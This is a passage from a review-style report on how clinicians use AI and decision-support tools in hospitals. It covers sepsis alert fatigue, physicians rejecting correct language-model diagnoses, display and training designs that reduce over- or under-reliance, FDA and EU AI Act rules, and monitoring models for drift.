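Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026), in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, surveyed doctors in training about an older, rule-based sepsis alert at a Pennsylvania hospital. It appeared whenever a doctor opened the chart of a patient who met the criteria. Sixty-seven trainees found the alert or its linked treatment tool unhelpful, and they gave these reasons most often:

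| Reason | Share of the 67 trainees |
|---|---|
| The patient clearly did not have sepsis | 75% |
| The patient was already receiving treatment | 69% |
| The alert appeared too often | 67% |
| It interrupted at the wrong moment | 51% |

Only 92 of the 673 trainees answered the survey, and annoyed users may have been more likely to reply. But some faults are clear from the design. The menu of reasons for dismissing the alert had no option for a patient already in treatment. Choosing one of the listed reasons would have silenced the alert for a while, but the screen didn't show this, and 45% of the trainees familiar with the alert didn't know they could suppress it. A third also had nurses contacting them about the same alerts.

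Alerts can also come too late or too early. A clinical leader whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed in Boston gave the example of warning a doctor at discharge about a critical test result from five days earlier, when the team has already made most of its decisions. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used a sepsis model called the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). The doctors wanted to confirm alerts by examining the patient, which is impossible before any signs appear. The developers therefore delayed alerts until the patient had a sign of organ dysfunction, giving up some warning time to make the alerts easier to believe.

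With some alerts, a doctor has to acknowledge a problem and then find the right order on another screen. One of the Boston clinicians found that alerts worked best when they brought up the order. But attaching orders isn't enough by itself. The Pennsylvania alert linked to a tool that offered antibiotics, fluids and tests, yet only 9 of the 80 trainees who knew about the alert had ever used the tool, and 23 didn't know they could open it from the alert.

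Clinicians sometimes override an alert but still plan to address the problem it flagged. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, primary care doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. In 88% of these overrides, the doctor's chosen reason was a plan to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some doctors commented that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug or that another physician was responsible for the decision. A hospital would need to check what happened next to tell whether a delay was sensible or the reason was only an excuse.

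Hospitals often keep poor alerts running because a missed event is more visible than wasted time. Members of the Boston hospital's alert committees told Khan and Schnipper that their colleagues preferred too many alerts to too few, partly because they feared a safety incident or a regulator's citation. One information systems employee considered a 20% acceptance rate very good.

### Who responds, and how quickly

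Henry and colleagues report that clinicians typically respond to between 6% and 45% of a system's alerts, unless the hospital assigns dedicated staff. The response rate was much higher for TREWS at five Johns Hopkins hospitals between 2018 and 2020. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of its 31,591 alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours.

Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 71% of the evaluated alerts for patients who had it according to a later analysis of their records, and in about 25% of those for other patients, so they did not simply agree with the alerts. Harmful ignoring is most likely among the 29% of sepsis alerts that they did not confirm, although some of those patients may have received prompt treatment anyway.

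Clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for sepsis patients who were younger, lacked typical symptoms or were severely ill in other ways. Those patients are harder to judge, so an alert could be especially valuable. Dismissals were also more common on evening and night shifts, even after adjustment for how the patients presented, which seems more likely to reflect tiredness or workload than clinical judgment.

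When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, they ordered antibiotics about 1.85 hours sooner than when they dismissed it or didn't respond. The alert may not account for the whole difference, because obvious cases are easier to confirm and quicker to treat. The same problem affects the evidence on deaths. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* credits TREWS with reducing sepsis mortality in a "prospective multisite trial", but *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* correctly classes the research as a cohort study, which did not assign patients to the tool at random.

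In the TREWS data, emergency department clinicians were 22% more likely than others to evaluate a sepsis patient's alert within three hours. Clinicians who had recently responded to another alert were also more likely to do so. Timely responses were less likely when there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which is consistent with alert fatigue. Recent use measures familiarity with the tool rather than seniority, so these results do not show whether senior doctors responded differently from junior ones.

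Evidence on nurses and doctors is mostly descriptive. In the interviews by Henry and colleagues, emergency department nurses said they used TREWS to get patients in front of a doctor sooner and to start work at triage. Doctors described it as a prompt to consider another diagnosis. Because nurses and doctors may do different things when they respond to an alert, a hospital should measure their responses separately.

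A hospital can also send the alert to someone else. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) announced the results of a study of the Epic Deterioration Index, a model that estimates whether an inpatient is about to get much worse. At its 11 New Jersey hospitals, the highest scores automatically triggered an alert to a rapid response team of critical care specialists. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients.

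| Outcome among high-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with a rapid response activation | 25.3% | 37.5% |
| Deaths | 23.1% | 18.6% |

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, rightly calls the result an association, because the study compared two periods. After adjustment for differences in risk, the odds of death fell by 18%, equivalent to a drop in mortality of about 3.3 percentage points, compared with 4.5 before adjustment. If the 12-point rise in activations explained the whole adjusted drop, more than one in four extra activations would have had to prevent a death, which seems too many. The alerts may also have made other activations faster, or care may have improved for unrelated reasons.

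Randomized evidence is scarcer. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients to a machine-learning sepsis alert or usual care. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it. The gain is modest, but because the trial was randomized, it is better evidence that the alert itself changed what staff did.

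### Rejecting a language model's correct answer

Doctors sometimes reject good advice that they have asked for, which alert fatigue can't explain. In the randomized trial by Goh and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4 alone scored far higher than the physicians who could use it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 26 senior physicians and 24 residents had an hour for up to six written cases. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit of access to GPT-4 ran from −4 to 8 points, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Sánchez points out that the trial did not test the proposed explanations, which included poor prompting and physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

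Later studies help separate these explanations. Everett and colleagues gave physicians a version of GPT-4 with instructions for working through a diagnosis together (*From Tool to Teammate*, 2026). Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues randomized 97 clinicians, mostly kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult written cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5 (*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 2026). Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions before and after seeing answers from a model that searched medical literature and cited its sources (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026).

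The last column shows how much of the gap between unaided clinicians and the model closed when clinicians used the model. The model-alone figure for Chanda and colleagues is calculated from their other results.

| Study | Model | Clinicians without it | Clinicians with it | Model alone | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, two ways of working | Customized GPT-4 | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% | 47% and 67% |
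| Chanda and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout with search | 70.8% | 82.6% | about 87.5% | 71% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

The tasks and scores differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. Clinicians now gain much more than they did in the first trial, but in all four studies they still did worse than the model alone. Treatment decisions fit the same pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians scored higher with GPT-4 than with ordinary resources, although *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that they took longer and did not automatically outperform the model.

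Poor prompting can't be the whole explanation, because clinicians in the kidney trial saw a ready-made suggestion and didn't have to write a prompt. In 178 responses, the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Clinicians corrected only 85 of these, an under-reliance rate of 52%. If they had accepted all 178 corrections and kept their own right answers, they would have been right in about 91% of responses, well above GPT-5 alone.

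Bentegeac and colleagues also report that 1 of 69 right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But the 69 appear to include answers that GPT-5 had confirmed, so the true over-reliance rate is probably higher than 1.5%. They found no clear difference by years of experience, certification or specialty, but the trial was too small to rule one out.

Doctors in the dermatology study rejected correct advice more often when they judged that none of the citations supported the model's answer. They adopted 34% of useful corrections in those cases, compared with 77% when they judged that at least one citation supported the answer. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because doctors who already agreed with an answer may have judged its sources more generously.

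Rejecting unsupported answers was a reasonable rule, but the doctors applied it too strictly. They kept 23 of the 25 right answers that the model contradicted without apparent support, but they also rejected 33 of 50 useful corrections, for a net gain of 15 right answers. Accepting every unsupported answer would have produced 50 corrections and 25 new errors, a net gain of 25.

Jackson and colleagues cite real deployments, not just experiments, in which clinicians also rejected recommendations that contradicted their first judgment, and patient outcomes did not change. A tool can't correct clinicians' mistakes if they follow it only when they already agree with it.

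Direct comparisons provide only weak evidence on whether senior clinicians ignore outputs more than junior ones. *When Performance is not Enough* (Roller, Budde and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which eight physicians estimated the risk of infection after a kidney transplant. With a prediction model, the four junior physicians' AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.64, while the four senior physicians' fell from 0.68 to 0.61. The model alone reached 0.72. If the senior physicians had ignored the model, their score would have stayed about the same, so the decline must have another cause, quite possibly chance.

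### Why ignoring costs more as tools improve

Suppose a physician is right in 70 of 100 cases on her own, and her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. If she ignores the tool completely, she is still right in 70, because it neither corrects her mistakes nor causes new ones.

| Tool's accuracy | Corrections lost | Errors avoided | Net effect of ignoring it instead of always following it |
|---|---|---|---|
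| 60% | 18 | 28 | 10 more right answers |
| 80% | 24 | 14 | 10 fewer |
| 95% | 28.5 | 3.5 | 25 fewer |

A doctor who is skeptical of the weakest tool protects her patients, but if she is equally skeptical of the best one, she misses about eight corrections for each error she avoids. A habit learned from a bad tool can therefore become harmful after the hospital buys a good one.

Better alerts have the same effect. In the earlier sepsis example, ignoring every alert means missing eight useful ones, whether the specificity is 90% or 98%. For each useful alert missed, staff avoid about 14 checks at 90% specificity but only four or five at 98%.

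Some tools now clearly detect more than the staff's existing methods. *P-WIN deployment* tested a model in a children's intensive care unit from January to April 2026. The model caught 73% of critical events, such as resuscitation or an unplanned breathing tube, one to 24 hours ahead, while the clinicians' regular team huddle caught 23%. It produced 0.21 alerts per patient per day, or about four a day on a 20-patient unit, so alert fatigue would be a weaker excuse for ignoring it.

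Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, describes a Harvard-led study in which the language model o1-preview, already an old model, matched or surpassed physicians at emergency triage and case management. But "AI" is not always better than staff. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* reports that common early warning scores often detect fewer than 25% of events, and that clinicians often notice subtle signs before the scores change. A hospital needs to know which kind of tool it has before it tells staff to override it less often.

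### The clinicians' case for caution

Clinicians remain responsible for the decision. The doctors Henry and colleagues interviewed said they would consider a TREWS alert but rely on their own judgment if they disagreed. Several worried that regulators might use such systems to standardize care and push doctors to treat patients they believed did not have sepsis. A doctor who has to answer for harm from following an output has good reason to want evidence she can check.

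The model may also lack facts that the clinician has. An emergency physician told Henry and colleagues that the system "can't help you with what it can't see". A nurse can notice that a patient looks worse than his recorded vital signs suggest, or learn from his daughter that his confusion is normal for him. In a written test case, the model and the doctor read the same text, for which somebody has already selected the relevant details. Bentegeac and colleagues accept that GPT-5's lead on such cases can't justify replacing clinicians with it in practice. The calculation above should therefore use the tool's accuracy on the hospital's own patients, which may be much lower than its score on written cases.

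This objection is stronger for some outputs than for others. What a clinician sees at the bedside can be a good reason to dismiss a sepsis alert, but kidney specialists rejected correct diagnoses in cases where they had no extra information.

Finally, clinicians have seen little proof that acting on many of these tools helps patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only 3 of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts measured results in real care. When Henry and colleagues asked what would persuade clinicians to act before symptoms appeared, some wanted clinical trials, while others said they would need to see cases where they had dismissed an alert and the patient turned out to have sepsis. A hospital can provide the second kind of evidence by reviewing dismissed alerts and showing staff the cases they missed and the false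 alarms they were right to ignore.

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a larger randomized trial at several South Korean hospitals. In its stepped-wedge design, groups start using the tool at different, randomly chosen times, so the researchers can separate the tool's effect from general improvements in care better than they could with a simple before-and-after study.

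## Choosing how to show outputs and train users

A hospital can reduce over-reliance by making staff distrust a tool, but they will then also reject more of its correct outputs. Displays and training are more useful if they help clinicians tell right outputs from wrong ones. Few studies measure both how often clinicians accept wrong outputs and how often they reject correct ones, so an improvement in one doesn't prove that a change is worth making.

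### Before or after the clinician's own judgment

A sepsis alert has to appear before the nurse makes a judgment, because it is meant to reach nurses who haven't yet thought of sepsis. With marked images and language models, the hospital can either show the output immediately or ask clinicians to record their own answer first. The main argument for waiting is anchoring, since a physician who starts from a suggested diagnosis may not look far beyond it.

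In Everett and colleagues' trial of a customized GPT-4, 27 physicians saw the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own, and 43 saw them afterwards. Overall scores were similar, at 85% for physicians who saw the model's answers first and 82% for those who saw them afterwards. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient's care, the first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. Years of experience had no significant effect on scores.

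The one comparison of the two orders in the review by Jackson and colleagues also favored showing the output first. These results don't support a rule that clinicians should always judge first. However, in the GPT-4 trial, the model alone did much better on the cases than physicians without it, so almost anything that gave it more influence would have raised scores. The trial also had no planted errors. Pesapane's mammography study did, and radiologists followed wrong advice only slightly more often when it came first.

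Whether to show the output first probably depends on how good the tool is. In this invented example, showing it first makes clinicians adopt more outputs, both correct and incorrect.

| | Clinician judges first | Output comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Useful corrections adopted | 50% | 70% |
| Wrong outputs adopted | 20% | 40% |
| Net gain with a strong tool (50 chances to correct a mistake, 30 to introduce one) | 19 right answers | 23 right answers |
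| Net gain with a weak tool (30 chances to correct a mistake, 50 to introduce one) | 5 right answers | 1 right answer |

Language models can also anchor on the physician's answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model answered first, even though its instructions were to disregard the physician's answers. A second opinion that repeats the first is worth little and may falsely reassure the physician. The system could instead produce its answer from the case alone and hide it until the physician has committed to an answer.

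Judging each case before seeing the AI's output took clinicians about a minute longer per case in the trial, although that difference could be due to chance. But it gives the hospital the unaided answers it needs to measure over-reliance, and it keeps clinicians practicing without the tool. Those benefits seem worth the extra time when the tool isn't clearly better than the staff who use it.

### Withholding uncertain outputs

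A tool can also hide the outputs that are most likely to be wrong, an approach called selective prediction. Developers usually test it by simulation, assuming that clinicians who see no output decide as they would have without the tool. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, checked that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

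The clinicians worked through written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. For each patient they decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic lung disease. They judged three cases without AI and then six with a model that scored the likelihood of each disease. One group saw every score. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong scores, and a few right ones, with a message that the model "defers to you".

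The table covers only the decisions for which the model's score was wrong or was one of the few right ones chosen for withholding.

| | Accuracy | Treated without needing it | Needed treatment but didn't get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Scores shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Scores withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores removed the extra unnecessary treatments, but compared with when they worked without AI, clinicians still missed 11 more treatments for every 100 that patients needed. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the patient didn't have the disease, although everyone in this group had first ticked a box confirming that a withheld score was not an opinion. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other diseases.

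The missed treatments are a reason to be careful about withholding scores, but not to prefer showing wrong ones, which caused just as many. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may explain part of the change from that baseline, but not the difference between the two AI groups.

The effects varied between groups of clinicians:

| Group | Accuracy lost with scores shown | Accuracy regained by withholding | Extra missed treatments with withholding, compared with no AI |
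|---|---|---|---|
| Never used decision support (181) | 12 points | 3 points | 13 points |
| Had used decision support (78) | 9 points | 9 points | 2 points |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants (66) | 18 points | 13 points | 10 points |
| Physicians (191) | 10 points | 2 points | 11 points |

Clinicians familiar with decision support recovered fully, perhaps because they understood better what a missing score meant. They were also older and more often physicians. Being physicians probably doesn't explain their result, since physicians as a whole regained only 2 points, but age or some other difference might. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test these subgroup differences for statistical significance because the groups were too small.

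The experiment was also close to a best case for withholding. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could hide every wrong score and very few right ones. A real tool has to use its own confidence estimates to choose what to hide. If a well-calibrated model hides predictions with 60% confidence, about six in ten of them are right, and clinicians lose the chance to correct their own mistakes with them. The tool also still shows wrong predictions that have high confidence.

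If a hospital does withhold outputs, a missing output should not look like a low score. A message such as "Not assessed: check for pneumonia yourself" would probably be safer than a blank space or a polite deferral, though the experiment didn't test that wording.

### Explanations

An explanation may list the data that raised a patient's risk score, color part of a scan or give reasons in prose. The 2025 preprint of the review by Jackson and colleagues includes 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, had no effect in six and worsened it in two.

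Explanations can improve clinicians' average performance while also making them more likely to accept the tool's errors. In three studies, explanations led clinicians to accept wrong outputs more often, and two of those three are among the five that found better performance overall. In such cases, explanations help on average because the tool is usually right. In two other studies, however, explanations of wrong advice reduced clinicians' trust in it.

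A persuasive explanation can support a wrong output because it describes how the model reached the result without showing that the result is true. Suppose a model gives a 70-year-old woman a high sepsis score and lists her low blood pressure, fast pulse and confusion as the reasons. The nurse checks the chart and confirms all three. But the woman started a new blood pressure drug yesterday, which could explain them all. The drug isn't in the model's data, so it isn't on the list, and checking the list more carefully wouldn't reveal the mistake. A language model can make the problem worse because it can write a fluent case for either of two competing diagnoses.

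Explanations are more useful when they point clinicians to evidence that would look different if the output were wrong. A box around a possible polyp does this, as does a citation the doctor can open. Heatmaps help less reliably. Radiologists in Pesapane's study followed fewer wrong recommendations when they saw heatmaps, but heatmaps barely helped in the 2023 experiment with biased models.

Hospitals can't decide who should get explanations based on experience alone. In one study in the review, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain. In another, the experts who found the explanations useful performed worse. Before introducing explanations, a hospital should therefore test them on both correct and incorrect AI outputs, and compare the results with those for the same outputs shown without explanations.

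### Confidence signals and nudges

A tool can also indicate how far to trust each output. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this in a randomized trial with 72 physicians trained to use language models. Each physician judged six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the advice contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a percentage and traffic light beside each recommendation.

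According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models from different companies each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating determines the color of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it is 100%, and orange in between. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90% and the three ratings were 95%, 90% and 70%, the average would be 85% and the light would be red.

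Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best direct evidence that a display can improve how physicians use a language model's advice, but the score combines all six cases, so the physicians may have rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice or both. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure.

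The benefit in practice would probably be smaller. If the whole effect came from the three cases with errors, the gain in each would be about 15 points. With a model that is wrong in 10% of cases instead of half, the average gain would fall to about 1.5 points. Deliberate errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. Models trained on similar text can make the same errors, so all three could give a wrong recommendation a high rating. A hospital should test the lights on the tool's natural errors and, in particular, measure how often a green output is wrong.

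Qazi and colleagues planned to examine whether physicians' experience changed the effect. With about 36 physicians in each group, they could detect only a very large difference.

Outside medicine, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that confidence information did not make people more accurate or faster at using an automated aid in a vehicle-management task. Some earlier experiments did find benefits, possibly because participants were also doing a second task and had less opportunity to check the advice themselves. If so, confidence signals may be more useful on a busy ward than in a quiet office.

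In a clinical study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall but made it worse when the AI was highly certain, possibly because of automation bias. Another study in the review found that clinicians agreed more often with advice phrased as an instruction than with neutral information. An instruction such as "give antibiotics" would therefore probably lead to less under-reliance but more over-reliance than a neutral output such as "sepsis risk 40%".

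### Dividing responsibility

Hospitals often tell staff that the clinician remains fully responsible for the decision. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, July 2026) reports a randomized experiment that tested whether such statements change how physicians use AI. Ninety-six physicians in China each diagnosed 10 written cases, first alone and then after seeing advice from GPT-5.2. They could revise their diagnosis when it differed from the AI's.

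A control group of physicians got no statement about responsibility. The others read that they were fully responsible, that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers, or that responsibility was "dynamic", meaning the system reminded them of it when they disagreed with the AI.

| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 15.0 points |
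| Full | 59.6% | 19.3 points |
| Equal | 49.6% | 38.3 points |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 4.0 points |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference. The reminders raised accuracy by 12.5 points compared with the control group. Equal responsibility left physicians much more confident than they should have been. It may also have reduced their accuracy, but that result was not statistically significant.

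The equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and revised their answers at similar rates, but their final accuracy differed by 22 points, so they must have differed mainly in which answers they changed. Liu and Wu don't report how accurate the advice was, so we can't calculate over-reliance and under-reliance rates.

Some of the results are surprising enough to need replication. Physicians who took more of GPT-5.2's advice were less accurate, even though the model should do well on cases adapted from a medical licensing exam. The 4-point confidence gap is also implausibly small if it is an average of each physician's absolute gap, as Liu and Wu define it. Each physician judged only 10 cases, so one lucky answer changes their accuracy by 10 points. Each group had only 24 physicians, too few for a useful comparison by experience.

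If the result holds up, the timing of the reminder may matter more than what it says about liability. A message that appears when the physician and the AI disagree also prompts the physician to look at the case again, and a hospital can show such a message without settling who is liable for mistakes. The hospital would need to record the physician's answer first. Liu and Wu warn that staff could come to ignore the reminders, as they do other alerts.

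### Training on the tool's failures

Teaching clinicians in an AI literacy course that models make mistakes and should be checked doesn't seem to be enough. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who had taken such a course still did much worse with flawed advice than with error-free advice. Jackson and colleagues found that education about AI did not change clinicians' trust in it, and that knowing more about AI either had no effect on their decisions or made those decisions worse. The tick-box in the selective-prediction experiment, a very small piece of training, didn't prevent missed treatments either.

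Practice on cases where the tool fails should teach clinicians something more specific than a course that only warns them it makes mistakes. A radiologist could learn, for example, that the software tends to miss cancers in dense breast tissue. She would then know when to search harder and when she can reasonably rely on the software's marks.

The evidence for this kind of practice is still indirect. The clinicians who had used decision support before coped better when scores were withheld, but they had not been randomly assigned to use it. Medical schools have begun to try the approach. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then worked with a chatbot in a web application. The pilot combined teaching and practice instead of comparing them. A randomized trial could give one group an AI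 literacy course and the other the same hours of practice, then measure over-reliance and under-reliance in both groups on new cases.

A hospital can build a practice set in the same way as the test set of past cases described earlier. Three details seem important:

- **Include right outputs that clinicians often reject.** If every practice case contains an error, trainees will learn to distrust the tool, and under-reliance will rise.
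- **Explain the pattern behind the errors.** Feedback alone may not be enough, judging by the earlier experiments with the invented drug.
- **Ask trainees why they changed an answer.** A supervisor can't tell from the final answer whether a trainee looked at the image again or simply trusted the AI.

All staff should know how often the tool is wrong in normal use, because the practice set will contain far more errors. Otherwise they may be too suspicious of the tool on the ward.

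### Different displays for newer and experienced clinicians

It seems reasonable to give junior staff a display that protects them more from wrong AI suggestions. In the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists did worst when the suggestion was wrong. In the selective-prediction experiment, withholding scores helped nurse practitioners and physician assistants much more than it helped physicians. A hospital could ask residents to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's output and let specialists see it straight away.

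For most tools, the case against varying the display by clinicians' experience is stronger. Years in practice did not predict who benefited from AI in the large chest X-ray study or affect scores in the GPT-4 trial. Newer clinicians also often have the most mistakes for a tool to correct, so hiding or delaying its outputs could do them more harm than good. A resident and a senior physician discussing the same patient could also be looking at different information, and each version of the display would need its own testing after every update.

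A better default is to give everyone the same display and vary the training and supervision. New users of any seniority should practice on cases where the tool is wrong. If a test on the hospital's own cases shows that one group follows many more wrong outputs than the other, adding a second reader for that group's difficult cases would be simpler than adding a second display. Separate displays would make sense if such a test showed that the same display helps one group and harms the other.

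### US and EU rules

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision-support software only if it counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains where the agency draws that line. The current version dates from January 29, 2026, and replaced one from January 6. It is guidance, so it isn't legally binding, but it interprets four conditions in a law that is. Software falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets all four:

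1. It does not analyze medical images, signals such as an ECG trace, or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

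Software that marks mammograms fails the first condition. The FDA also says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth, because users are unlikely to have time to review the reasons for its recommendations. It adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can therefore avoid regulation as a device, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours can't. By the same reasoning, most sepsis alerts would probably count as devices.

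Software that offers a single diagnosis or treatment would normally fail the third condition. But the FDA says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) describes this as an easing of enforcement. The change could increase anchoring, since a physician who sees one diagnosis has no competing suggestion to consider.

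The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating the intended users and patients, the data the software needs, how they built and tested the model, and how well it performed. The output should also point out missing or unexpected data for the patient. The most important information should come first, to avoid overloading the user. These recommendations are sensible, but the studies of explanations suggest that clinicians who can review the reasons for an output may still not notice when it is wrong.

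According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the system's output.

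This duty does not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The obligations for many high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, amended the Act to delay them. According to the European Parliament, they now start on December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review lists medical devices in the second group.

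Literacy courses make clinicians aware of automation bias, but such courses have a weak record. Neither Article 14 nor the FDA guidance sets a maximum over-reliance rate. A hospital that wants to know how often clinicians follow a tool's wrong outputs should ask the vendor for evidence before signing a contract, or test this itself.

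## Retraining the model as patients change

An AI tool can perform worse after two years because the hospital's patients, treatments or records have changed, even if the hospital chose a good display and trained its staff. Depending on what changed, the right response may be to move the alert threshold, recalibrate the model's probabilities or retrain the model on newer data.

### What can change

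A hospital's mix of patients may change over time. At a general hospital in Perth, Western Australia, the average age of emergency patients rose by 1.7 years over a six-year test period, and patients came back more often, according to Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*. A model can remain accurate for older patients if it was trained on enough of them and age still affects the outcome in the same way.

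The event a model predicts can become more or less common. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes models of acute kidney injury that researchers built using admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003. By 2012, the rate of kidney injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the models increasingly overstated the risk, though their AUROC stayed at about 0.75. Several changes usually happen at once, and here the patients had also become older and more likely to have diabetes or cancer.

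When the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome changes, the same patient has a different risk than before. EuroSCORE predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. In Great Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% between 2001 and 2011, so patients appeared sicker, but the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Deaths fell from 73% of the predicted number to 37%, presumably because surgery and aftercare improved.

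A new policy can also suddenly change the outcomes a model was built to predict. In *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay*, Duckworth, Burns and colleagues (2025) built a model to predict the care patients in Southampton would need after leaving hospital. Around March 2022, more patients began leaving with a low level of extra care and fewer with the highest level, probably because discharge policy had changed.

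Changes in record-keeping can affect a model even when the patients stay the same. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, tested a sepsis model on past records from a German community hospital. The share of patients who would have triggered an alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, probably because each record had come to hold more observations. The share with sepsis was 1.7% in both years, so even if the model caught every case, at most 14% of flagged patients in 2018 and 10% in 2021 could have had it. Neither the AUROC nor a standard measure of the model's usefulness for decisions changed significantly, but staff would have had 45% more flagged patients to check.

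### What to monitor and when to act

| What to monitor | When it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as age, test results and missing data | Immediately | A changed relation between inputs and outcome |
| Outputs, such as average risk and number of alerts | Immediately | The reason for a change, and whether the outputs are still right |
| Outcomes compared with predictions | Days to years later | Anything that happened too recently |

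Amusa and colleagues point out that US and European regulators encourage monitoring but don't specify how to detect a loss of accuracy.

One common check on a model's inputs is the population stability index. For each category of patient, the hospital multiplies the change in that category's share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old share, then adds up the results. If patients with breathing problems rise from 20% to 35% of arrivals and everyone else falls from 80% to 65%, the index is 0.084 + 0.031 = 0.115. By convention, 0.1 to 0.25 is moderate drift and anything higher is substantial.

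An alarm based on this index can be too sensitive. At the general hospital in Perth, the index for patients' main complaint was above 0.25 in every quarter but one, yet in 2018 the original model performed about as well as the retrained versions. Input checks can also miss changes that hurt a model's performance. *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026) tested a trigger that retrained models when it detected drift. It worked well on several other kinds of data, but on heart-rhythm recordings it did much worse than daily retraining, because the trigger barely detected the change in how the signal related to the diagnosis.

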